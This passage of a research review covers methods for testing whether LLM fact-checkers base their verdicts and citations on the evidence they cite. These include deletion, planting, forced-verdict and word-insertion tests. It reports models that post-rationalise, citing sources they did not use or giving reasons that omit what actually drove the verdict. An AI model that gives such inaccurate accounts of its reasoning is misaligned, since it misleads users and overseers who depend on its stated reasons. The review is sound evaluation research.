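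Masking a name also removes meaning, since nobody could confirm that an unnamed country has developed a vaccine, so some of this fall might not be due to memory. Lu and Setiawan therefore ran the same test on a model too old to have learned the outcomes. Its results moved in the opposite direction, which makes memory the more likely explanation. In another experiment, they discarded all evidence that they couldn't date to before the claim. This left more than half of the claims with no evidence, yet accuracy fell by only 6.3 points, from 84.4%.

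Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, repeated the removal test several times on each claim. The model gives a verdict and cites sentences from a document, the evaluator deletes those sentences, and the model tries again. All the claims were originally supported or refuted. A model that goes only by the evidence should therefore switch to "not enough information", and its accuracy, measured against the original labels, should drop to zero. These are the results on FEVER, with the last two columns worked out from the paper's relative scores:

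| Model | Accuracy with all evidence | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with standard training on FEVER | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with REAL training | 96% | 1% | 0% |

FEVER's annotators missed some of the evidence, so a model may be right to keep its verdict after one deletion. Missed evidence could explain most of the accuracy Gemini retained after the first deletion, since that accuracy nearly vanished after further deletions. It can't easily explain the fourth row, where models that kept a verdict often cited an irrelevant sentence or none.

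The most accurate model in the table thus depended least on its evidence. It was trained only on claims with sufficient evidence, so it had no reason to learn to answer "not enough information". Still, it was right 86% of the time, whereas choosing at random between "supported" and "refuted" would have been right only about half the time. Deng and colleagues attribute such results to remembered facts. Telltale phrases in the claims probably contributed too, because RoBERTa scored 79% from claims alone on a version of FEVER with just those two labels. But the fine-tuned Llama was similarly insensitive to evidence on three other datasets, so FEVER's phrasing is unlikely to fully explain the result.

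Deng and colleagues propose a training method, REAL, that adds a second copy of each training claim with the evidence deleted and "not enough information" as the correct answer. It fixed the problem almost completely on FEVER and largely on the other datasets.

A model can also learn to answer "not enough information" for the wrong reason. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained models on examples where a fixed placeholder replaced the evidence. BERT-type models then recognised the placeholder perfectly but never chose "not enough information" when the evidence was on topic but insufficient. Qwen2.5-7B, a large language model, recognised 96% of 54 such cases before this training and 1% after it. The 96% overstates its ability, because it chose that label too often in general. An evaluator who blanks out the evidence could pass a model that can't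 tell whether real evidence is sufficient. REAL's examples are harder because the rest of the document stays in place.

In a complete fact-checking system, an automatic validation rule may override the model's answer. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 claims that their system had wrongly labelled "not enough information". In 33 cases the model had received complete evidence. It declined to decide in 15 of these, and in the other 18 it reached a verdict but a validation rule overturned it. A removal test on such a system should therefore record the model's answer before the rules apply.

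### How much the benchmarks require

A model can pass the removal test just by matching words between the claim and the evidence. Whether that is enough for a high score depends on the benchmark. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied LLMAggreFact, a collection of nine datasets in which a model must decide whether a document supports a claim. They had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for 30,400 examples and sorted the reasoning into six types.

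The most common type of reasoning by far was finding a passage that directly states or contradicts the claim. Combining information from several places was much rarer overall, though it occurred in about half of the examples in one dataset of news summaries. Step-by-step checking made up no more than about 0.9% of any dataset. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that high scores mainly reflect an ability to find and match the relevant text.

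They illustrate the weakness of matching with the claim that water boils at 100°C and a document that gives the boiling point as 212°F. MiniCheck-7B, a specialised verifier, rejected the claim. A smaller model that writes out its reasoning was right to accept it, but falsely equated 100°C with 100°F before giving the correct conversion.

The study probably overstates how common simple matching is. All the reasoning came from one model, GPT-4o-mini, and Rao and Callison-Burch kept only the 24,100 examples where its label agreed with the reference label. The discarded fifth may well include many of the claims that need more than matching. The reasoning GPT-4o-mini wrote may also differ from how it reached its answers. Matching is a legitimate way to check a claim when the evidence states the answer outright, so a model may deserve its high score on a benchmark full of such claims, even though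 the benchmark is easy.

### From a suspect group to a single verdict

Claim-only and evidence-only scores describe a whole dataset. They can cast doubt on every "refuted" verdict for a claim containing "did not", even though the model may have checked some of those claims properly. The removal test at least gives a result for each claim.

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, come closer to judging individual verdicts. They asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence and counted a model as confident if it always gave the same answer. They then supplied evidence altered to point the other way if the model was right, or accurate evidence if it was wrong.

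DeepSeek-V3 was confidently right on 61% of the claims, and it kept its verdict in 72% of those cases when given the altered evidence. Llama3-8B did so in 30%. When DeepSeek-V3 was confidently wrong, accurate evidence corrected it 41% of the time, compared with 67% when it was wrong but unsure.

Sun and colleagues count it as a success when a model keeps a correct verdict despite false evidence, which is reasonable if the aim is to be right. But the same behaviour is a warning sign if the verdict is supposed to rest on the cited evidence, because the model may be ignoring that evidence. It might also have read the altered evidence and rejected it as implausible.

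Deleting the evidence can identify claims that a model can classify without it, but can't show whether the model used the evidence when it was present. Suppose a model has memorized that Brian Helgeland is American. It will answer "refuted" to the claim about the director of *Legend* with or without the two passages. When the passages are present, the verdict could come from them, from memory or from both, and deleting them doesn't reveal which.

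## Checking the explanation against the evidence it cites

The usual way to check whether a written explanation is grounded is to split it into statements, find the passage cited for each one, and decide whether the passage supports it.

Suppose a system correctly refutes the claim that the director of *Legend* is English. Its explanation is: "Brian Helgeland wrote and directed the film. He has won an Academy Award and is an American citizen." It cites passage A for the first sentence and passage B for the second. Passage A names Helgeland as writer and director, while passage B gives his citizenship but doesn't mention the award.

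| Statement | Cited passage | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Helgeland wrote *Legend* | A | Yes |
| Helgeland directed *Legend* | A | Yes |
| Helgeland has won an Academy Award | B | No |
| Helgeland is an American citizen | B | Yes |

The cited evidence supports 75% of the statements. Helgeland has won an Academy Award, so a statement can be true and still fail the check. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of quotations in medical answers, uses the term "unsupported addition" for a claim like the second sentence, which the cited text supports only in part.

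The share depends on how the evaluator splits the text. Counting whole sentences would give 50%, because the second sentence is not fully supported. The share also treats every statement as equally important. If passage B mentioned the award but not the citizenship, the result would still be 75%, but the explanation's only reason for the verdict would be unsupported. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators rated the importance of 1,913 claims in answers written by language models. Only 25% were main points, so an unweighted share can largely reflect minor details.

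### Explanations copied from fact-checkers

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) were the first to generate explanations for verdicts automatically, in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*. They used articles from PolitiFact, which end with a short summary of the journalist's reasons. Their model processed the rest of each article, about 39 sentences on average, and picked the four it predicted would be closest to the summary. They trained one version only to pick sentences, and another to pick sentences and predict the verdict jointly.

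Copied sentences will nearly always be grounded in the article they come from, so the human evaluation looked at other qualities. For each of 40 claims, three annotators ranked the journalist's summary and the two automatic explanations on coverage of the important points, redundancy, contradiction and overall quality. The journalists' summaries came first overall, with an average rank of 1.58, followed by the joint model's explanations at 1.90 and the other version's at 2.03. But the annotators often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.32 for overall quality and −0.1 for contradiction, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

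In a second test, two annotators read each explanation and used it to judge whether the claim was true or false. Both were right for 40% of the journalists' summaries, 30% of the joint model's explanations and 24% of those from the version without verdict training. The low figures are partly due to sentences that make little sense out of context. For example, when the claim was that Gwen Moore was Wisconsin's most absent member of Congress, the explanation from the version without verdict training ended with the article's question about whether she was, and omitted the answer.

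Neither test measured whether the chosen sentences had influenced the verdict. Even in the joint model, the part that predicts the verdict takes the article as input and doesn't have to rely on the four sentences the other part selects.

### Hiding the citations

Large language models write explanations in their own words, which can distort the evidence or add to it. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, tested the citations in such explanations. They gave a model a claim, its correct verdict and a set of numbered passages, and asked for an explanation with citations. They then chose one passage, deleted every citation of it, and asked annotators which sentences should cite that passage.

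If C is the set of sentences that originally cited the passage and P is the set the annotator picks, then

precision = |P ∩ C| / |P| and recall = |P ∩ C| / |C|

and the two combine into an F1 score. In the *Legend* example, only the second sentence cites passage B. An annotator who picked both sentences would have a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

The annotators see the whole explanation, so they can tell which posts are meant in a sentence like "Such posts are typically part of a long-running scam". An entailment model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, normally receives that sentence without the text that identifies the posts. This may be why the two entailment models that Xing and colleagues tried as automatic annotators agreed poorly with people, scoring 0.34 and 0.29 on the same kind of agreement scale. GPT-4 scored 0.65, and five other language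 models scored between 0.51 and 0.59.

GPT-4 also wrote the best explanations. Human annotators gave them an average F1 of 0.74 when GPT-4 had selected the passages and 0.63 when people had. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored no higher than 0.53. The annotators checked only one passage per explanation, so Xing and colleagues had GPT-4 check all of them. With an F1 of 0.6 as the pass mark, GPT-4 judged that only 31% of its own explanations had accurate citations throughout when people had selected the passages, and only 9% when it had selected them itself. The explanations based on its own selections drew on about five passages instead of three, which gave them more chances to fail.

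These percentages depend on the choice of judge. GPT-3.5 passed 66% of the explanations, while GPT-4 passed only 31% of the same set. A low score doesn't always mean a bad citation, since two passages may contain the same fact and an annotator could reasonably pick sentences that cite the other one. The method can also miss distortions. If an explanation described Helgeland as English and cited the passage on his citizenship, an annotator might still match the two correctly, because they are obviously about the same thing.

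### What goes wrong in generated explanations

In *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) classify the errors in explanations, using "faithful" to mean grounded in the evidence. One claim they use as an example is that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy wrote a list of political jokes, which web users had credited to Fritz Edmunds. An explanation that mentions "Fritz Foxworthy" garbles a name in the evidence, which is an intrinsic error, while one that credits Elon Musk adds a name from outside the evidence, which is an extrinsic error. Kim and colleagues apply this distinction to names and figures, events, and descriptive phrases, which gives six types of error. The other three are incoherent reasoning, overgeneralisation and irrelevant evidence. Saying that Foxworthy is famous for his "You might be a redneck if" jokes is an example of irrelevant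 evidence. The evidence supports the statement, so it would raise the share of supported statements while contributing nothing to the verdict.

To reduce these errors, Kim and colleagues had several copies of a model debate each explanation. One debater looked for errors using the list of error types, and another without it. They revised their criticisms in response to each other until a third model judged that they agreed, and a fourth then rewrote the explanation.

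Human annotators checked the explanations for 20 claims. When GPT-3.5 simply wrote an explanation, 4 of the 20 were error-free, and the annotators found 25 errors in total. With debate, 6 were error-free and the total fell to 17, an encouraging but small gain. When the model was asked to reason step by step first, only 1 was error-free and the total rose to 42.

The debaters also raised false alarms. In the paper's example, one objected to the sentence "The claim suggests that comedian Jeff Foxworthy wrote a list" on the grounds that the claim doesn't suggest this, although it plainly does.

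Automatic evaluation would have missed most of the problems. GPT-4 Turbo gave the explanations average scores between 4.7 and 4.99 out of 5, although for every method, people found errors in at least 70% of the explanations they checked. Its scores had a rank correlation of at most 0.15 with the human judgements. GPT-4 Turbo did best when it had the list of error types and rated one sentence at a time.

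### Faulty explanations behind correct verdicts

Xing and Kim gave their models the correct verdict, so their results don't show how often a model that reaches its own verdict is right with a faulty explanation. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CANDY*, counted such cases directly. They collected 20,435 true and false claims from Chinese fact-checking sites. Eleven models each judged and explained 2,000 of them, sampled at random to match the dataset's mix of dates and topics. Two annotators compared each of the 22,000 explanations with the fact-checkers' evidence, and a third settled disagreements. They found 4,891 flawed explanations:

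| Main fault | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invents facts or sources | 132 | 1,571 |
| Gets real facts wrong | 71 | 1,269 |
| Contradicts itself | 72 | 242 |
| Misreads the claim | 68 | 294 |
| Generalises too broadly | 58 | 658 |
| Too cautious to be informative | 27 | 424 |
| Ignores the instructions | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 428 | 4,463 |

The 428 correct verdicts with flawed explanations make up 8.8% of all flawed explanations. The paper presents this figure as the share of correct verdicts that had flawed explanations, but that share must be much lower because most verdicts were correct. If the models were right about 75% of the time, roughly the accuracy reported elsewhere in the paper, then about 16,500 verdicts were correct and 2.6% of them had flawed explanations. Under the same assumption, about 81% of wrong verdicts had flawed explanations.

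Self-contradictions and misreadings make up 33% of the flawed explanations behind correct verdicts but only 12% of those behind wrong ones. One possible reason is that such errors often don't change the verdict. In one explanation from the paper, Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid from 2009 to 2018, "for a total of 8 years". The arithmetic is wrong, but a verdict on whether he played there would still be right.

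The 2.6% estimate is far below the 13% to 20% of reasons that Ghafoor and colleagues found inadequate behind correct verdicts on health claims. Ghafoor and colleagues counted differently, scoring each reason separately and requiring it to be sufficient for the verdict. The Chinese study probably also missed some faults. The fact-checkers' evidence averaged about 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and the flawed explanations 208, so the evidence can't have covered everything in them. Invented details that agreed with the correct verdict would have been particularly easy to miss.

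### When the statements pass but the verdict doesn't follow

Even if every statement in an explanation is supported, the statements may not justify the verdict. For example, a system could correctly report that Helgeland directed *Legend* and that the film is set in London, then conclude that the claim about his nationality is false. The verdict is right and 100% of the statements are supported, but neither statement is evidence about his nationality.

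*RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of social media posts with images, includes a separate rating for the verdict. A verdict is "justified" if it is consistent with the reasoning and evidence, "overconfident" if it is stronger than the evidence supports, and "hallucinated" if it contradicts the reasoning or evidence. Three annotators applied this scale to 40 posts, along with separate scales for reasoning and use of evidence. On a range from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, the system AgentFact scored 0.95 for its use of evidence but 0.76 for the justification of its verdicts. An older system, LEMMA, scored 0.80 and 0.43. Both systems were evidently better at citing evidence properly than at keeping their verdicts within what it supported.

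AgentFact correctly answered "false" to the claim that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China. A human fact-checker traced the photograph to a 2004 sentencing rally in Wenzhou and found that the people in it were convicted criminals, not politicians. AgentFact instead cited a page of search results titled "3,619 Death Row Inmate Stock Photos" and a general article on China's anti-corruption campaign, neither of which identifies the people in the photograph.

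Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, propose an automatic version of this check for "supported" verdicts. Their measure is

WSP = (number of "supported" verdicts whose cited text entails the claim) / (number of "supported" verdicts)

where WSP stands for Warranted Supports Proportion and an entailment model makes the decision. A verdict without usable cited text counts as a failure. A system could get a high WSP by answering "supported" only in the easiest cases, so Dey and Collomosse report accuracy alongside it.

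Accuracy and WSP can differ widely. On 5PILS, a dataset where each claim comes with several retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B was 76% accurate with a WSP of 35%. On FEVER, Gemma2-9B was 89% accurate with a WSP of 50%, but the entailment check was probably too strict. The models received only the sentence that FEVER's annotators had selected, and across three models the check still rejected 38% of the "supported" verdicts that matched the reference label. Some of those models may also have quoted too little of the sentence. Gemma's WSP therefore doesn't show that half of its "supported" verdicts on FEVER had bad evidence. When the check accepted a citation on FEVER, the reference label was "supported" 98% of the time. Dey and Collomosse recommend WSP for comparing systems, not as an absolute measure of how often evidence is adequate.

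Statement-by-statement checking is especially likely to miss one of the failures Dey and Collomosse list, which they call patchwork aggregation. Take the claim that the director of the 2015 film *Legend* is English. One passage confirms that a film called *Legend* came out in 2015, and another that Ridley Scott, the director of *Legend*, is English. Each part of the claim has support, but the passages are about different films.

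Splitting a claim too rigidly can also make the verdict less accurate. When Gemma2-9B had to find separate evidence for the who, what, when, where, why and how of each FEVER claim, its accuracy fell from 89% to 61%. Checking the collected evidence against the full claim raised it to 79%. Splitting each claim into as many simple facts as it contained, instead of six fixed categories, raised accuracy to 93%, so the fixed categories seem to have caused most of the drop.

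### Automatic checkers

People can't check every explanation by hand. Verifying each claim from scratch for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* cost about $7.50. Specialised models are much cheaper. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained FaithLens, a model with 8 billion parameters that decides whether a document supports a statement and explains its decision. Its average F1 across 12 datasets was 86.4%, about the same as GPT-5.2's 86.1% and above MiniCheck's 80.7%. Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. Splitting the statements further raised FaithLens's score by only 0.2 points. But most of the 12 datasets come from the LLMAggreFact collection, where Rao and Callison-Burch found that simple matching is usually enough, so these results may not extend to explanations that combine many passages.

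Recent general-purpose models have also become good at this narrow task. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one annotator identified 46 unsupported claims in a sample of 101. Gemini 3 Flash flagged all of them and GPT-5.2 all but one, and each wrongly flagged at most five of the 55 supported claims. However, GPT-5.2 was stricter than a second annotator, flagging 12 claims that this annotator accepted. These results look far better than GPT-4 Turbo's in the debate study, but the models are newer, and judging individual claims is easier than scoring explanations from 1 to 5.

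Checkers are better at detecting that something is wrong than at identifying what is wrong. In *GANDR* (2026), an automatic checker for legal answers found 87.5% of the statements that people thought needed attention, and people agreed with 80% of its warnings. But when it had to label statements as "supported", "partial", "unsupported" or "miscited", it matched the human label only 46% of the time. Its warnings are therefore useful for deciding what a person should read, but its labels are not useful for counting types of error.

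A checker can itself be right for the wrong reason. The human validation of GANDR covered its labels but not the reasons it gave for them. During training, FaithLens received a reward if its explanation led a weaker model to the correct label. This favours explanations that are useful to a reader, but an explanation could earn the reward without describing how FaithLens reached its decision. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, but only where the label was correct. These ratings would not reveal an explanation that had nothing to do with the label.

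### Grounded explanations that the system never used

An explanation can be supported by the evidence it cites and still be unfaithful, as with the system that bases its verdict on the word "English" and finds the Helgeland passages afterwards. Xing and colleagues gave their model the verdict so that it could explain the output of an existing classifier. Such a model can cite every passage accurately without any information about how the classifier reached its verdict.

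Grounding an explanation better in the evidence doesn't make it faithful. The debate method's revisions can remove invented names and unsupported statements, but they may also make an unfaithful explanation harder to recognise, because an obvious mismatch with the evidence is one of the few warnings a reader gets.

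## Testing whether the verdict depended on the stated reason

An evaluator can test whether the stated reason produced the verdict by changing the passages, the verdict, the justification or the claim and checking whether the rest of the output responds as it should.

### When a citation is faithful

Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. An evaluator can check retrieval and support by reading. Causal effect is harder to establish, as their example about the capital of Germany shows.

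Suppose a model has two documents, one identifying Berlin as the capital and one about Berlin's nightlife. It answers "Berlin" and cites the first. If it took the answer from that document, the citation is faithful. If the answer came from training and the model then picked a document that agreed, the citation is a *post-rationalisation*. The output is the same in both cases. A model that post-rationalises might also cite the nightlife document just because it contains the word "Berlin", but a reader could spot that mistake.

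Wallat and colleagues derive two testable requirements from their definition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or draw it from another source. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer doesn't change, the citation should stay the same. Their experiment tests the second requirement.

### The planting test

The test has four steps:

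1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The evaluator copies a few words from one of the model's statements into a passage that the model didn't cite for that statement.
3. The model answers the same question again, using the altered passages.
4. The evaluator checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for the statement.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

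Wallat and colleagues ran the original test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to give answers with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer, and the model received five passages for each. It cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it had judged that passage relevant but not cited it, in 55% when it had cited the passage for something else, and in 12% when the passage was chosen at random. These percentages cover only the answers in which the original statement reappeared, roughly two-thirds of the total.

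The 57% often given as the headline figure measures how often planting a phrase in a passage led Command R+ to cite it, not how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. Because the model could cite several passages for one statement, it may sometimes have added the altered passage while keeping the original citation.

### A control for the planting test

The model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control, in which the model answers from the same passages without them. The attributable rate is

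Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

where each term is the probability that the model cites the passage in question. They also required exactly one citation per sentence, so a citation of the altered passage had to replace the original one. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions:

| Passage that receives the words | Cited with the words | Cited without the words | Attributable rate |
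|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 0 of 371 | 14.0 points |
| Taken from a different question | 40 of 371 (10.8%) | 0 of 371 | 10.8 points |
| Already cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 (84.1%) | 69 of 69 (100%) | −15.9 points |

For a passage that was retrieved but not cited, the control must be zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model, which always picks its most probable next word, then repeats its original answer. The 14.0% is therefore entirely due to the planted words.

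The last row shows why the control matters. Here Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the answer. Across their four datasets, the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, which looks like rampant post-rationalisation. But they had chosen passages that the model was already citing for another sentence, so the rate without any planted words was 100%. When they counted only citations attached to the right statement, the attributable rate was between 10.6 and 19.7 points. (Wallat and colleagues also describe counting citations for the selected statement, so their 55% may not have this problem.)

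Both the 14.0% and the original 57% come from the variant in which the control is zero, so the control doesn't explain the gap between them. The studies used different models and citation rules, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer, whether or not the original words reappeared.

They also tested whether training a model to answer correctly improves its citations. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. On Natural Questions, their attributable rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, about the same as the original model's. None of the agents improved significantly on any dataset, and R-Search was significantly worse on one, at 5.9% against 2.9%. The study could reliably detect changes of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The researchers also gave the agents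 fixed passages, although the agents had learned to run their own searches. Still, the result makes sense, because a reward for the final answer is the same whichever passage the model cites.

### What a moved citation means

A citation that moves to the cartoon summary was evidently not a reliable record of where the answer came from. But Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may simply have been following instructions, since the altered passage does contain the planted words and their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits.

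Passing the planting test is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because the test only catches post-rationalisation that relies on matching words. A model could reach its verdict by remembering that Heath Ledger played the Joker, then compare the passages carefully and cite the article about him every time.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue that researchers have to look inside the model to settle the question. They ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes, from one run to the other to see which ones affected whether the model cited a document.

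The decision whether to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same entity, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss could restore more than 90% of missing citations by amplifying certain components by 20%, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. This suggests that answering and citing are partly separate. However, the detailed analysis covered one model and simple questions with a single short document, so it examined whether the model cited at all, not which of several passages it would cite.

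### From questions to claims

These are all question-answering tests, so their rates shouldn't be applied to fact-checking. Even among Khan and Bhuyan's datasets, the original Qwen model's rate ranged from 2.9% to 14.8%. But the method transfers to explanations with citations. If a fact-checker cites a passage for the statement that Brian Helgeland directed *Legend*, an evaluator could copy part of that statement into a passage about ticket sales and see whether the fact-checker cites that passage instead.

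This would test the citation but not the verdict. In the Joker example, the model may have taken its answer from the article about Ledger and then cited the wrong passage. A fact-checker could also base its verdict on good evidence and cite something else. The evaluator can't solve this by planting the verdict in a passage, because a passage that says "refuted" would be leaked evidence. The deletion test that Deng and colleagues applied to fact-checking models comes closer to testing the verdict, because it checks whether the verdict stays the same when the cited sentences are removed.

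### Forcing a verdict and corrupting a justification

Devasier tested the link between a written justification and the verdict, using real-world claims from AVeriTeC. The model, LLaDA-8B, is a diffusion model that can fill in blanks in any order, so Devasier could set either the verdict or the justification in advance and have the model generate the other.

In the forced-verdict test, Devasier inserted the wrong verdict and had the model write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the correct one. In the other 56%, the model rationalised the wrong verdict. Another language model classified the errors as faulty logic in 37% of all cases, invented facts in 13% and some other error in 6%.

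One claim was that the United Nations had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. According to the evidence, the region had never been an item on the Security Council's agenda. When Devasier forced the model to call the claim true, it wrote that the region's absence from the agenda indicated its removal. Devasier had chosen the verdict before the model wrote this explanation, though a reader might take it for the reasoning behind the verdict.

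For the corrupted-justification test, Devasier gave these justifications back to the model and had it fill in only the verdict, after masking words such as "true" and "supported" that would reveal the answer. The model's accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when it received the justifications written by AVeriTeC's annotators. The verdict can therefore depend strongly on the justification.

Some of that dependence may be on individual words rather than on the argument. With corrupted justifications, the model was right about 73.4% of the false claims but only 17.2% of the true ones. Devasier notes that after masking, a justification for "refuted" often still contains a word like "hoax" or "satire", whereas one for "supported" loses most of its clues. The model may then default to "refuted" on the assumption that claims under scrutiny are usually false. The published figures imply that about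 71% of these claims were false, so always answering "refuted" would have scored higher than the model's 57.3%.

### How an early verdict can still depend on the justification

LLaDA-8B's verdict is normally fixed before the model has written most of the justification. This is compatible with the strong effect of corrupted justifications, because that test supplies the justification from the start. If x is the claim and evidence, y the verdict and z the justification, a normal run draws y from something close to p(y | x), whereas the test measures p(y | x, z).

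Devasier also blocked the model from giving a verdict until it had written a set share of the justification. Accuracy was 86.2% with no delay and 86.6% with a delay of 25%, when the model had written little beyond the formatting. It fell to 79.2% at 50% and to 71.9% at 90%, which is about what always answering "refuted" would score. The model had often favoured the correct verdict early on, then switched to a wrong one as errors accumulated in its justification, an effect Devasier calls refinement drift. Giving the justification more influence over the verdict lowered accuracy, so a developer who wants both accuracy and faithfulness may have to improve the justifications first.

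The study covers one diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The model received evidence that annotators had already collected, chose between only two labels, and had room for a justification of about 48 tokens. Most language models write from left to right, so a justification placed before the verdict is complete when they write the verdict. The finding about timing may not apply to them, although their internal computation could also determine the verdict before the justification is complete.

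### Adding a word to the input

Another way to test a written explanation is to change the input and see whether the explanation mentions the change. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, insert a few words into the input. If the model's prediction changes, the inserted words evidently made a difference, so the new explanation should mention at least one of them. If it mentions none, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful.

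One of their examples comes from natural language inference. The first text describes a man in a black suit, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted "neutral", meaning that the first text neither implies nor contradicts the second. Adding "blue" before "suit" in the second text changed the prediction to "contradiction", which is correct because the suit is black. But the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the suit's color.

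The same test would work on a fact-checker. Suppose a system refutes the claim that the director of *Legend* is English but supports it when "famously" is added before "English". An explanation that covers only the director's nationality would fail the test, because it omits the word that changed the verdict.

Atanasova and colleagues tested versions of T5-base, a small language model, on three datasets of inference and commonsense questions. They inserted either random adjectives and adverbs or text from a model trained to produce insertions. In the worst case, an insertion changed the prediction for 67.45% of inputs, and the explanation did not mention the inserted text in 87.54% of those cases. Both happened for 59.04% of all inputs. The highest such rate on the inference dataset was 37.04%.

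These rates can rise as the evaluator makes more attempts to find a failure. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 20 GPT-written insertions per input, so rates from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

The inserted word may also not be the real reason for the change. "Famously" could make a model give more weight to the word "English", and an explanation that cites "English" would then be partly right. Atanasova and colleagues assume that such cases are rare but didn't test this. An explanation can also leave out one influence and accurately report others.

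Their input reconstruction test works in the opposite direction, building a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checking whether the model makes the same prediction. In one case, the model predicted "neutral" and explained that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. But given just "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted that the first implies the second. The stated reason was therefore not enough to produce the original prediction. By this test, up to 40% of explanations on a commonsense dataset were unfaithful.

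Some of the T5 models wrote the explanation without being given a label, and others were given a label to explain. Neither design consistently produced more faithful explanations, so an explanation written before the verdict does not necessarily describe how the model reached that verdict.

### Training for faithful explanations

Researchers have begun to use such tests as training targets. The insertion test alone would be a poor target, because an explanation that repeated the whole input would always pass. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, therefore also penalise explanations that mention an inserted word when it made no difference. For each insertion, they define

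I = 1 if the insertion changed the decision, otherwise 0

M = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion, otherwise 0

The model receives a reward when I = M. The score for a dataset is the correlation between I and M. A model that always or never mentions the insertion scores zero.

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with two types of insertion, a random word and a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". With random words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. With hints, they report 0.664 and 0.607, but the paper gives the same numbers for a different task, so one pair may be an error.

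In that other task, the models learned to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this but still didn't mention the insertion in their explanations. So a model can have usable information about what influenced its decision and still leave that information out when asked for a reason.

Training on one type of insertion barely helped with the other. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on random words, but Qwen showed no similar effect, and neither model did when trained on hints and tested on random words. Before training, Cheah and colleagues also labelled which insertions mattered, and they didn't update these labels as the model changed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels rather than from more faithful explanations.

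Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, constructed examples of good explanations for the model to imitate. They masked each word of an input in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's prediction fell:

influence of w = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

Here ŷ is the model's original prediction. The word with the greatest influence became the model's one-word explanation. After training on these explanations, Tulu-2 7B more often named a word whose removal changed its judgement of whether a post was positive or negative, with the share rising from 12% to 30%.

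Even the constructed explanations passed this test only 34% of the time, so masking a single word often doesn't change the prediction. The training also taught the model to predict the result of masking a word, which is what the test measures. Doi and colleagues found some improvement on other tasks and with other kinds of explanation, which suggests that the model learned more than how to pass this one test. But these were simple classification tasks, very different from writing a justification that combines several passages.

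*Self-CTRL* (2026) instead proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an outsider predict what the model will do on related inputs. By this standard, "I refute claims that contain the word 'English'" would be an excellent explanation from a fact-checker that followed that rule. Developers would know what to fix, even though the rule is a terrible reason for a verdict.

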